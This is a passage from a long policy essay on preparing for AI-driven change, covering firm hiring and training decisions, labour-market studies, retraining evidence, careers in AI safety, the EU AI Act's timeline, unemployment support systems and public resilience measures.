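| Trying an AI tool in one team | Cancelling the subscription | Days |
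| Letting AI draft work that a person approves | Changing the procedure | Weeks |
| Building everything on one supplier's agents | Rebuilding permissions, tests and records | Months |
| Ending human review of a product | Having someone learn a system nobody has read | Months or years |
| Dismissing experienced staff | Recruiting people and rebuilding lost knowledge | A year or more |
| Ending junior hiring | Training a new generation | Five years or more |

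Ending junior hiring is especially risky because the damage takes years to appear. Suppose a firm has 20 senior analysts. Each year two leave, and two juniors who have finished five years of training replace them. If the firm stops hiring juniors in 2027, it saves money and has no shortage until 2032, because earlier recruits are still finishing their training. If it starts hiring again as soon as the shortage appears, the first new seniors won't be ready until 2037, by which time it will have lost half of its senior analysts.

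A firm that stops training juniors could try to recruit seniors elsewhere, but that won't work if its competitors have stopped training too. Each firm also has a reason to let others pay for training and then hire the people they trained. A company that keeps its juniors can protect itself if it can persuade them to stay, but it can't maintain the supply of seniors for a whole profession. Firms in the same trade could share the cost of an apprenticeship scheme, which would reduce the temptation to leave training to others.

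### What a firm could do this year

An insurance company with 300 employees may not know how fast AI will change its business. It could start with one kind of claim, such as water damage, and randomly assign each new claim to be handled with or without AI agents for three months. Randomly assigning every new claim avoids the problem METR had with developers who held back tasks. The company would measure how soon customers got their money and how many errors a later audit found, not how much time staff felt they had saved. It would then already know which work it can delegate if AI spreads quickly, and would have avoided paying for tools that don't help if AI spreads slowly.

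The company also has to find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. It could slip a few known errors into the claims they check and count how many they catch. If the reviewers miss most of the errors, requiring a person to approve every claim offers little protection, and the company should fix the review process before it gives AI more to do.

A firm that wants to stay free to change supplier could keep its test claims, instructions and records in its own systems and try a second company's model on them twice a year. Block's goose is similarly a separate layer on top of language models. Keeping these materials and running the trials costs little, and it is useful whether the firm wants to switch to a much better model next spring or escape a price rise in 2032.

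A business can postpone large layoffs and still shrink by not replacing people who leave. If 8% of employees leave each year, a staff of 300 falls to about 234 after three years. The business could agree with staff in advance that managers will review the plan if AI agents handle, say, 90% of claims without correction for two quarters in a row. A rival that dismisses people at once may have lower costs in the meantime, so a firm with thin margins may not be able to wait that long.

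A freeze on all hiring, however, would also stop the supply of new experts. Suppose training a junior costs $30,000 a year more than the junior's work is worth, or $150,000 over five years, and a trained senior is then worth $400,000 to the firm if it still needs one. If the firm must commit to all five years, it should hire the junior only if the chance of needing a senior is above 37.5%. If it will know after two years whether AI can do the senior's work, and can stop the training then, it risks only $60,000 and should hire if the chance is above about 19%. Even a firm that thinks AI will probably take over the work could therefore keep hiring a few juniors. This calculation leaves out the loss to juniors, who would have spent two years on training that was then stopped, so the firm should tell applicants about the risk and teach them skills they could use elsewhere.

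## What can people do about their work and education?

Graduates can choose what to study, which jobs to apply for and how much to save, though they can't control how many juniors a firm hires. Good choices depend partly on whether AI is already changing the job market, and the two best-known studies on this reach different conclusions.

### Whether AI has reduced hiring

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for American firms. The sample covers 3.5 to 5 million workers a month, up to June 2026. The paper ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could do, and compares the most exposed two fifths with the rest.

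Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations exposed to AI fell by about 11% after November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out. In other occupations it rose by about 10%. Employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell 19% relative to the others (1 − 0.89/1.10), up from 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them.

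AI may not be the cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth and found a gap of 18 percentage points for the youngest workers. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points. Also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8, which could be due to chance. Education may be a rival explanation, or it may reflect AI's effect, since language models are good at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. Exposed and unexposed jobs had also started to diverge before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records.

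Critics have blamed high interest rates in particular for the fall in entry-level hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) replied in February, in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, that rates don't explain why entry-level hiring fell so much more than other hiring. The gap has kept widening since then, long after rates peaked.

The other study, by Humlum and Vestergaard, covers chatbots and pay in Denmark. Its latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), finds no effect on earnings or hours, even though most employers in exposed occupations now have chatbot projects and new tasks such as checking AI's work are widespread. An updated summary under the study's earlier title, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, including in early-career jobs.

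The studies cover different periods. The Danish surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do hours of work unaided, while the American gap grew by four points in the year to June 2026.

They also make different comparisons. Humlum and Vestergaard compare workers and workplaces that took up chatbots with those that didn't. This method would miss a firm that hasn't adopted chatbots but has stopped hiring juniors because it expects AI to improve soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, which would catch such a firm but also picks up anything else that happened to jobs exposed to AI at the same time, such as software companies hiring too many people during the pandemic.

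A small average effect can also hide a large effect on a small group. If 8% of a country's workers are in their early twenties and their employment falls by 19%, total employment falls by only 1.5%. But this can't fully reconcile the two studies, because the Danish result also holds for early-career jobs.

Someone looking for a first job this year faces fewer openings in American occupations exposed to AI, whatever the cause. The cause matters more to someone choosing a degree. If the shortfall comes from pandemic over-hiring, it should close before they graduate, but if it comes from AI, it will probably keep growing.

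### What has happened to young mathematicians

Mathematics has changed much faster than the job market as a whole. Etingof and Gerovitch write in *Mathematics of the Future* (2026) that language models became able to do mathematical research in 2026 and can now produce a decent result within an hour. A student who began a five-year doctorate in autumn 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, has just finished it.

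Three graduate students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked young mathematicians how they felt about AI and published the answers in October. According to 凤凰网's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026), they had planned only a small survey for a letter to their department, but it spread to nearly 60 universities and drew 268 anonymous replies from graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. Of these respondents, 69.9% said they were now less likely to stay in academic mathematics, 76.3% said AI made a permanent post harder to get, and 76.5% felt less motivated to do research, according to 虎嗅网's *《模型一代》一文爆火，为什么年轻人是受AI冲击影响最大的人群* (2026).

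*AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) goes too far in taking the answers as the sign of a dying field. People who were worried had more reason to fill in the questionnaire and pass it on. The 70% figure also doesn't measure how far people's chances had fallen: a student whose chance fell from 30% to 25% counts the same as one whose chance fell to 5%. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) roughly estimates that 53% of new PhDs leave academia at once and only 30% ever get a permanent post, so most of the people in that 70% would probably have left anyway. However, the replies came in before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, and a survey today might well be gloomier.

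These mathematicians had already followed the usual career advice. They had chosen work that needs rare abstract judgement, and many had learned to use AI. 凤凰网 reports that more than half of those who use it for research dislike it, but over 60% of them pay for it themselves. About 17% of all respondents spend $200 a month, or $2,400 a year out of a student's income, largely because they fear falling behind in publishing. If every applicant for a post buys the same tool, none gains an advantage.

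Etingof and Gerovitch want departments to rely less on papers when they hire, and more on talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring. A young mathematician could start practising these now. These skills are useful in teaching and in many jobs outside universities, so the practice is worthwhile even if hiring committees keep counting papers.

### How good the usual advice is

People who ask how to prepare for AI tend to hear the same four suggestions. All are reasonable, but some would help much less if change came quickly.

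| Advice | In a slow scenario | In a fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Learn to use AI | Useful for years, with regular practice | Useful for a while, but methods date within months |
| Move to work that needs judgement or physical presence | Useful, since there is time to train | Buys time, but many others will want the same jobs |
| Keep skills broad | Makes later changes of job easier | Helps while people still do much of the work |
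| Save more | Pays for a job search or a course | Covers some months, but can't replace a career |

There is good evidence that AI helps people do many tasks better or faster, although programmers have misjudged their own gains. The evidence that it raises people's earnings is weak. According to a summary of *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Danish workers who adopt chatbots tend to move into higher-paid occupations, but too few have moved to affect average earnings. Chatbots may not have caused these moves, since ambitious people may be the first both to try chatbots and to change jobs. But a few weekends of practice take so little time that they are worthwhile for almost anyone with an office job.

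The best evidence for the advice to seek work that needs judgement compares occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data on Claude to separate occupations where people mostly use AI for automation from those where they mostly use it for augmentation. Employment of young workers fell where automation was common, while employment was flat or rising where augmentation was common, especially for experienced workers. But nobody has shown that a person who switches from the first kind of occupation to the second does better as a result. Beginners also face the problem that people usually learn judgement by doing the routine tasks AI is taking over. A beginner should therefore prefer an employer who will give them real work and correct it, even at somewhat lower pay.

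Nobody has tested whether broad skills protect people from AI, but economists have studied slower technological change. *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), by Eric Hanushek and colleagues, compares vocational with general education in eleven countries. People with vocational training found jobs more easily when young but were less likely to be employed later in life, probably because their skills went out of date. Vocational training may therefore be a better choice for someone who needs a job next year than for a 15-year-old.

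Savings can support people who lose their jobs, whether because of AI or for another reason. A person who saves 10% of their take-home pay for a year can cover nearly six weeks of their usual spending. Saving 20% covers three months, and saving 30% covers about five. Many low-paid people can't save that much, so this advice is close to useless for them.

### Whether retraining works

Researchers have tested retraining in large randomised trials, nearly all before ChatGPT, and the results depend greatly on the kind of programme. General programmes help unemployed people pay for a course of their choice. *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017), by the research firm Mathematica, reports a national American trial in which individual help from an adviser raised earnings over 30 months, but also offering money for training did not raise them further. Many people who weren't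 offered the money found training elsewhere, so the trial is better evidence on the effect of the offer than on the effect of training itself.

Sector-based programmes start with jobs that local employers are trying to fill. Staff select applicants who are likely to finish, teach them the skills for those jobs and help them get hired. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022) and found that the programmes raised earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly by getting people into better-paid industries. One of them, Year Up, gives low-income young adults six months of classes and a six-month internship. It raised their earnings by roughly $7,000 a year, and the gain lasted at least five years.

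The programmes turned away many applicants, so they might do less for the average person who loses a job than these results suggest. Year Up also trained many students for computer support and routine finance jobs, which AI may now be able to do. The method may still work for other jobs. Someone thinking of paying for a course can imitate it by asking how many of last year's students found work, and then calling the employers who hired them.

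In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman studied older workers who had lost their jobs to foreign trade. Their access to retraining depended partly on which official happened to handle their case, so comparing workers who got access with those who didn't was almost as good as a randomized trial. Those with access earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but by the end of the decade their yearly earnings were no longer higher.

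AI could make skills lose their value much sooner than they used to. During a two-year master's degree that began in early 2024, the best models went from managing programming tasks that take people minutes to managing ones that take more than a working day.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of a course matters. Suppose that each year there is a chance h that AI makes a skill worthless. A course that takes T years then leads, on average, to this many years of higher pay:

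(1 − h)^T / h

| Yearly chance that the skill becomes worthless | Years of higher pay after a one-year course | After a four-year degree |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.0 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 1.5 | 0.3 |

If the one-year course costs $30,000, including lost earnings, and raises pay by $8,000 a year, it takes 3.75 years to pay for itself. If the degree costs $120,000 and raises pay by $25,000 a year, it takes 4.8 years. At a 5% yearly risk, both are excellent investments. At 20%, the course just pays for itself and the degree doesn't. At 40%, neither does.

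A student who has already finished three years of the degree only needs to weigh the last one. That year costs $30,000 and leads to the full $25,000 a year, so it pays for itself in 1.2 years and is worth finishing even at a 40% risk. The formula also undervalues degrees in general, since they teach things that outlast any one skill, and some professions require them by law. It is most useful as a warning about long, expensive courses in a narrow technical skill.

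### Careers that might influence AI

Some people would rather help decide how AI affects everyone's work than adapt to it. *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk*, from the free career advice service 80,000 Hours, suggests technical safety research, policy work and computer security, among other paths. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists paid research placements, fellowships for people changing careers, and a course in Washington for technical people who want to work in policy. Most of the programmes say they don't require a PhD or earlier publications. Application periods are short, and many of this winter's programmes had stopped accepting applications by October, so anyone who wants to start next year should register interest now.

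Nobody has measured how much good one more person does in any of these careers, but journalism has at least one clear success. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and begun releasing former employees from the agreements. Few stories have such an immediate effect. Reporters need time to find sources, and policy advisers need time to earn trust, so someone who expects AI to transform the world within two years might do more good with skills they already have, especially if the field is short of those skills.

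### Whether to work inside a frontier developer

The sharpest dispute about these careers is over jobs at the companies that build the most capable models. Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, addressed an open letter to "the researchers I trained" on 8 October under the headline *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. He argues that the companies' safety work isn't slowing a dangerous race and sometimes conflicts with their main goal of releasing the next model. He also warns staff about motivated reasoning, writing that for years he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing the work he loved.

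Bengio wants people to join groups such as LawZero, the non-profit he founded in Montreal last year to build AI that won't deceive people and will follow their safety instructions. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. His advice is therefore also a way of recruiting, which he says openly.

A month earlier, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and left the industry. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on it, but didn't call it fake. Fortune (2026) reported that week that both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public while working on more powerful models.

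In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that former colleagues feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their place if they stop, but they may take part in enormous harm if they continue. Benton moved to METR because outsiders can't see what happens inside the companies, and thinks governments are unlikely to restrain AI until that changes.

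The usual argument for staying is that a safety researcher who resigns changes little except the company's culture, because the replacement will probably be almost as skilled but less worried about risk. If hundreds of cautious people left, the companies would disclose fewer incidents and have fewer staff who would object to a reckless release. Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. Some jobs also affect the models directly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, for example, Carlsmith (2025) announced that he was leaving a charitable funder to help design Claude's character.

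Opponents of working at AI companies doubt that one more employee makes much difference. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay for people considering such jobs, argues that no company has a workable plan for aligning AI that is smarter than people, and that a newcomer is unlikely to change the odds. A researcher who does make an important discovery may be legally unable to share it with anyone outside the company.

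Recent events offer some evidence for both sides. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes leading researchers who are pressing for change from inside their companies. But *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* (Dent, 2026) reports that three safety researchers have contested their firing and warned that it may discourage other employees.

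Whether a safety researcher does more good by staying at an AI company depends on how much they add there beyond what a replacement would, compared with what the same effort would add elsewhere. Suppose the researcher does 10 units of good in a year and a replacement would do 8. Leaving means losing 2 units, so an outside job that would otherwise stay empty is better if the researcher can do more than 2 units of good there. If the replacement would do only 3 because they wouldn't stand up to managers, leaving means losing 7 units, and few outside jobs make up for that.

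Bengio's argument is therefore strongest for people whose main work makes models more capable, as Coxon's did, and for junior safety staff with little say. It is weakest for people who can delay a release. Anyone who stays can guard against motivated reasoning by writing down now what would make them leave, such as a release over the safety team's objections, and giving the list to a friend outside the company.

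### Not everyone can move to the same safer jobs

Advice that works for one person can fail when everybody follows it. In the ADP sample, which has a larger share of exposed jobs than the country as a whole, about 57% of workers aged 22 to 25 were in exposed occupations in November 2022. If a tenth of those exposed workers had moved to the other occupations, the other occupations would have had to grow by 5.7/43, or 13%, to absorb them. They grew by about 10% in three and a half years, which didn't fully make up for the jobs lost in exposed occupations. If many people moved into plumbing or nursing, pay there would also fall unless demand rose too.

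In a French trial reported in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues measured this problem directly by varying the share of young, educated job seekers who got intensive help across 235 local areas. After eight months, those who got help were more likely to have a stable job than those who didn't. But part of the gain came from taking jobs the others would have got, especially where jobs were scarce, and the gain didn't last. A trial that only compared people who got help with people who didn't would have missed this displacement and made the programme look better than it was. Some trials of retraining may overstate its benefits for the same reason.

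The objection is weaker where employers can't fill their vacancies. A new nurse in an understaffed hospital treats patients who would otherwise have waited, without taking anyone's job. Saving money doesn't put anyone else out of work either. The objection is strongest where the number of places is fixed, as with permanent posts in mathematics. People in that position can do more together than alone. Mathematicians can press their departments to change how they hire, and MIT students took a small step towards acting together when they planned to write to their department about the trouble AI was causing.

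Film and television writers in the United States went further. Their union struck for 148 days in 2023 and won a contract that bars studios from making writers use AI. This gave about 11,500 people a protection that none of them could have negotiated alone. But the contract couldn't stop studios from commissioning fewer shows, which was the main reason the number of television writing jobs had fallen by about 42% by the 2023–24 season.

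## What must governments and public institutions build in advance?

The writers' contract limited how studios could use AI, but it couldn't support writers who had no show to work on. Supporting people who lose work takes public money and a system to pay it out, and no government can build that system in the month it is needed. Some other public measures are much quicker to set up. The table lists eight measures in order of lead time, with a real example of each.

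| Measure | Case | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | The US Census Bureau launched a new household survey early in the pandemic | About a month |
| Technical staff | Britain funded an AI taskforce in April 2023 and made it a permanent institute that November | 7 months |
| Testing models | The British institute published its first test results in May 2024 | 13 months |
| Incident reporting | The United States set up confidential reporting for pilots after a crash in December 1974 | 16 months |
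| School curricula | England began a review in July 2024 and plans to teach the new curriculum from September 2028 | 4 years |
| Income support | Massachusetts started replacing its unemployment benefits software in 2007 and launched the new system in 2013 | 6 years |
| Legislation | The European Union proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the last rules apply in August 2028 | 7 years |
| Treaties | Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in 2014 | 12 years so far |

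Each row is a single case, and some of the quick ones had unusual advantages. The British taskforce started with £100 million and the prime minister's support. The Census Bureau's survey was fast but rough, since fewer than one in ten of the households it contacted replied.

Good labour statistics also need a baseline from before the change. Most American states record what each worker earns but not the worker's occupation, so the records can't show whether junior programmers are losing work. A state that started recording occupations today would need a year or two of data before it could see a trend.

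The reporting system for pilots began after an airliner hit a hill near Washington, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, another crew had narrowly missed the same hill, but only their own airline heard about it. That system was voluntary, and compulsory reporting takes longer to set up. In March 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks, but the agency responsible for the detailed rules missed its October 2025 deadline. Britain is still considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

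A national curriculum has to last much longer than a school's homework rules, which can change within a term. A child who starts school in England at five in 2028 will be 16 in 2039, so the new curriculum would be a poor place for lessons on how to use a particular AI tool.

In the talks on autonomous weapons, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking governments last month to start negotiating, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Treaties can be much faster than that. Scientists announced the hole in the ozone layer in May 1985, and a treaty to limit the chemicals responsible came into force in January 1989. But only a few companies made those chemicals, substitutes were expected soon, and governments had agreed on a framework convention two months before the announcement.

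### What AI could do while Europe wrote its law

The EU's AI Act is the best-documented case of how long a major AI law takes. The next table lists its stages alongside METR's time horizon, the length of programming task that the best model completed half the time. The stages come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated this October.

| Date | Stage of the AI Act | Time horizon of the best models |
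|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law | About 10 seconds |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the final version | 10 to 20 minutes |
| February 2025 | Bans on certain uses apply | Just under an hour |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | Just over two hours |
| August 2026 | Most other rules apply and enforcement begins | Around the 16-hour limit of METR's test, or beyond it |
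| December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, apply | Unknown |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products apply | Unknown |

The European Commission's proposal classified AI systems by the risk of their use and had no chapter on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out nineteen months later, and the Council of member states and the Parliament added a chapter on such models during the negotiations. A faster legislature might have passed a law in 2022 that largely missed the most important development in the field. The slow process let lawmakers correct the text, but it also delayed the duties for these models until more than four years after the proposal.

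The rules on high-risk AI were originally due to apply in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in products. They depend on technical standards, which set out in detail how a company can comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026. According to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Council gave final approval to a postponement at the end of June 2026, about five weeks before the first rules would have applied.

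*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels has only gained time, because the law's requirements for high-risk systems are still too demanding. The delay also gave companies a reason to ignore future deadlines, since those that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than necessary and those that had ignored the deadline were better off.

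The first standard came 41 months after the Commission requested it. The Commission hasn't yet requested standards on general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long, the first of those standards would arrive in June 2030. Companies can follow a code of practice in the meantime, but only a formal standard gives them a legal presumption that they comply.

A narrow ban can take effect much faster. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), a press release from June, announced that the same amendments prohibit apps that make fake nude images of people. That ban began on 2 December, less than six months after the Parliament's vote. It forbids one thing that is easy to describe, so no committee had to define compliance first.

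### Why the United States paid everyone the same $600

In the last week of March 2020, almost 7 million Americans filed new claims for unemployment benefits. Before that month, the weekly record was under 700,000. Congress wanted to replace most of people's lost wages, and the natural way would have been to pay each person a percentage of their old pay. But each state runs its own system, some on software from the 1970s, and many could not quickly calculate individual amounts. Partly for this reason, Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's benefit, roughly the gap between the average wage and the average benefit.

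With the flat supplement, almost nobody's benefits exactly matched their old pay. Someone who had earned $500 a week and qualified for a state benefit of $250 got $850, or 170% of their old pay. Someone who had earned $2,000 and got a state maximum of $450 received $1,050, or about half. Peter Ganong, Pascal Noel and Joseph Vavra estimated in *US Unemployment Insurance Replacement Rates During the Pandemic* (2020) that 76% of eligible workers could get more in benefits than they had earned at work. This made the supplement politically hard to renew. When senators proposed paying a percentage of past wages instead that July, the association of state workforce agencies said most states would need 8 to 20 weeks or more to make the change.

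Speed still mattered more than precision that spring, and the money kept many families out of poverty. But the rushed payments also attracted thieves. The US Government Accountability Office later estimated that the pandemic unemployment programmes lost between $100 billion and $135 billion to fraud.

Britain did what the US states could not. On 20 March 2020 the government promised to pay 80% of wages, up to £2,500 a month, for workers whom employers kept on but had no work for. Employers could claim from 20 April. The tax authority managed this in a month because employers had reported each worker's pay every payday since 2013, through a system that wasn't built for a pandemic. The records had gaps, so many freelancers and people who had just changed jobs didn't qualify.

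### What automatic support for AI job losses would need

Trigger laws can start payments without a new vote, but most of the work is in building the systems that the trigger sets off. The United States already has an automatic programme, Extended Benefits, which pays unemployed people for longer when unemployment is high. Its basic form switches on in a state when the share of insured workers claiming benefits is at least 5% and at least 120% of the average for the same weeks in the previous two years.

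The second condition would cause trouble if AI reduced employment for good. Suppose a state's rate jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there:

- In the first year, 6% is 200% of the earlier average, so the programme is on.
- In the second year, the average is 4.5% and 6% is 133% of it, so the programme stays on.
- In the third year, the average is 6%, so the rate is only 100% of it and the programme switches off, although just as many people are out of work.

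The rule was designed for recessions, which are temporary. A programme for lasting job losses would have to respond to the level of unemployment as well as its rise.

It would also have to cover people who have never had a job. American unemployment insurance requires a work history, but the drop in young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI came mostly from firms hiring less. A graduate who can't find a first job can't claim benefits and isn't counted in the insured unemployment rate. Freelancers are in much the same position. Covering both groups would take new legislation, a way to verify their incomes, and probably payments that don't depend on past wages.

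States would then need current pay records, software that can handle ten times the usual number of claims, identity checks that work at that volume, and money that Congress has already approved. If benefits averaged $600 a week, each extra million claimants would cost about $31 billion a year. Sarma and colleagues also include portable benefits, which stay with workers when they change jobs, among the systems that take years to build.

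### What exists in late 2026

Governments have made the most progress on testing, though the testers have little power. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and attracted excellent technical staff despite paying less than companies do. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. But the institute can't compel a company to show it anything. In September the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and the institute didn't regain access for 17 days.

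Voluntary access could fail again in the same way, possibly just when a new model is most worrying. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the British government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Even if Parliament passes the clause, Britain's main leverage for enforcing it against companies based abroad would be access to the British market. The EU has a larger market and already has enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the AI Act.

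The United States, where most of the leading developers are, still relies mainly on their cooperation. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives signed an agreement with President Trump in September focused on self-regulation. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *This Is What Should Unite the Right and the Left on A.I* (2026), two former officials who guided AI policy under different presidents warn that unless the "distracted and sclerotic" government changes course, AI will overwhelm it.

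On 9 November, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is reproduced in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating the most capable models, publication of non-sensitive results, and rapid alerts about serious incidents. Developers promise to have ways to shut down models under their control, including during training. They also agree to support outside evaluation, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

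The declaration sets no dates, so nobody will be able to show that a signatory is late, and a country that wants to rely on the alert system can't tell whether to expect it in 2027 or 2032. On one of the harder questions, the signatories committed only to "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks*, the declaration also sets no common limits on risk, and a French safety group said it lacked teeth.

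The Dutch list has nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed when Stanciuc wrote. Macron wants to make market access conditional on agreeing to the principles, which would give the declaration some force if large economies joined.

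At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight. allAfrica (2026) reports that it would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and help for countries that can't afford them. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses.

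A year is probably too short to set up anything with real oversight. Governments agreed in September 2024 to create a UN scientific panel on AI and hold a regular global meeting on AI governance. The panel presented its first, preliminary report 22 months later, on the day the meeting opened, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Neither the panel nor the meeting has any power over companies, and an inspectorate would be much harder to agree on. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to press for the deadline. A document listing common tests and reporting categories is more realistic, and later agreements could build on it.

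Small countries can add one safeguard to their next AI contracts without waiting for a treaty. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said at the summit that a government buying access to a model should make the ability to cut it off in an emergency a condition of the sale. Such a clause would protect public services that use the model, but it wouldn't protect a Barbadian bank from an agent that someone runs abroad.

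### Defences that work whatever the source of harm

A government that can't control foreign AI can still build resilience at home, meaning defences that limit harm whatever its source. For example, a hospital that can treat patients when its computers are down is better protected against criminal gangs, rogue AI agents and floods. Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience partly because it doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do.

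Software patching shows both the value of preparing in advance and how it can fail. In March 2017, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. Two months later, a program called WannaCry used the flaw to spread around the world. It disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Many of those trusts hadn't installed the fix.

Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* measured this delay. After a fix came out for a flaw that attackers were known to use, organisations took about 55 days to fix half of the affected systems. Mass attempts to exploit such flaws typically appeared within five days. If organisations fix systems at a steady rate, the share still exposed after t days is:

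0.5^(t/55)

After five days, 94% of systems are still open to attack. To cut that to 10%, organisations would have to fix half their systems within a day and a half. Finding flaws faster does not shorten this delay, and may lengthen it if the same staff have more to fix.

Public institutions can be the bottleneck. Staff at the US government's National Vulnerability Database rate how serious each known security flaw is, so that others can decide what to fix first. They fell behind in February 2024, and by mid-May they had not analysed 93% of the flaws added since then, according to the security firm VulnCheck. AI agents can now search for flaws far more quickly than people could in 2024, but someone still has to write each fix, check that it doesn't break anything, and install it, sometimes on machines that keep patients alive.

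Britain's Cabinet Office says AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential flaws in government systems during two pilots. The number of serious flaws that remain unfixed after a week is a better measure of such a programme than the number found, since attackers use only a small minority of known flaws. Governments could reduce that number by paying the volunteers who maintain widely used free software, replacing equipment that can no longer receive fixes, and making updates automatic where a failed update wouldn't hurt anyone.

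Resilience offers little protection against an attacker that finds new ways in faster than anyone can respond, such as the superhuman AI in *AI 2027*. But it gives a country more time to respond to weaker attackers, and the country will need it even if AI progress stops tomorrow.

### Hasty rules and captured agencies

Governments often write bad laws when they are frightened. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one section of the act to collect records of nearly all Americans' phone calls. An independent oversight board examined the programme in 2014 and found no case in which the records had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

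The Patriot Act also had the usual remedy, an expiry date. Sixteen of its provisions were to lapse at the end of 2005, but Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen permanent. The section behind the phone records kept its expiry date, and Congress renewed it several times with little change. By June 2015, when the section was next due to expire, Edward Snowden had revealed the programme, the board had published its review, and supporters no longer had the votes for a simple renewal, so Congress ended the bulk collection. An expiry date forces legislators to make a decision, but it doesn't ensure a good one. It worked in 2015 because they had evidence by then from outside the agency that ran the programme.

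Expiry dates can also remove good laws by accident. A US law that protected companies when they shared information about cyberattacks had broad support, but it lapsed in September 2025 during a budget dispute, and Congress took six weeks to restore it. A sensible AI law would put expiry dates on its most burdensome rules, which legislators could renew, and make incident reporting and the testing agency permanent.

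The other common objection is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it oversees, with or without bribes. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had more engineers who understood the aircraft. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. AI agencies face the same imbalance of expertise. An agency that depends on companies' goodwill for access, as Britain's institute does, also has a reason not to offend them. Hiring good technical staff and giving them a legal right of access would reduce both problems.

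The confidential reporting system for pilots has a simpler safeguard. The aviation regulator pays for it, but NASA runs it and removes names from the reports, so pilots can admit mistakes to an organisation that has no power to punish them. Pilots and other aviation workers have sent more than two million reports. An AI equivalent could take reports from developers' staff in the same way.

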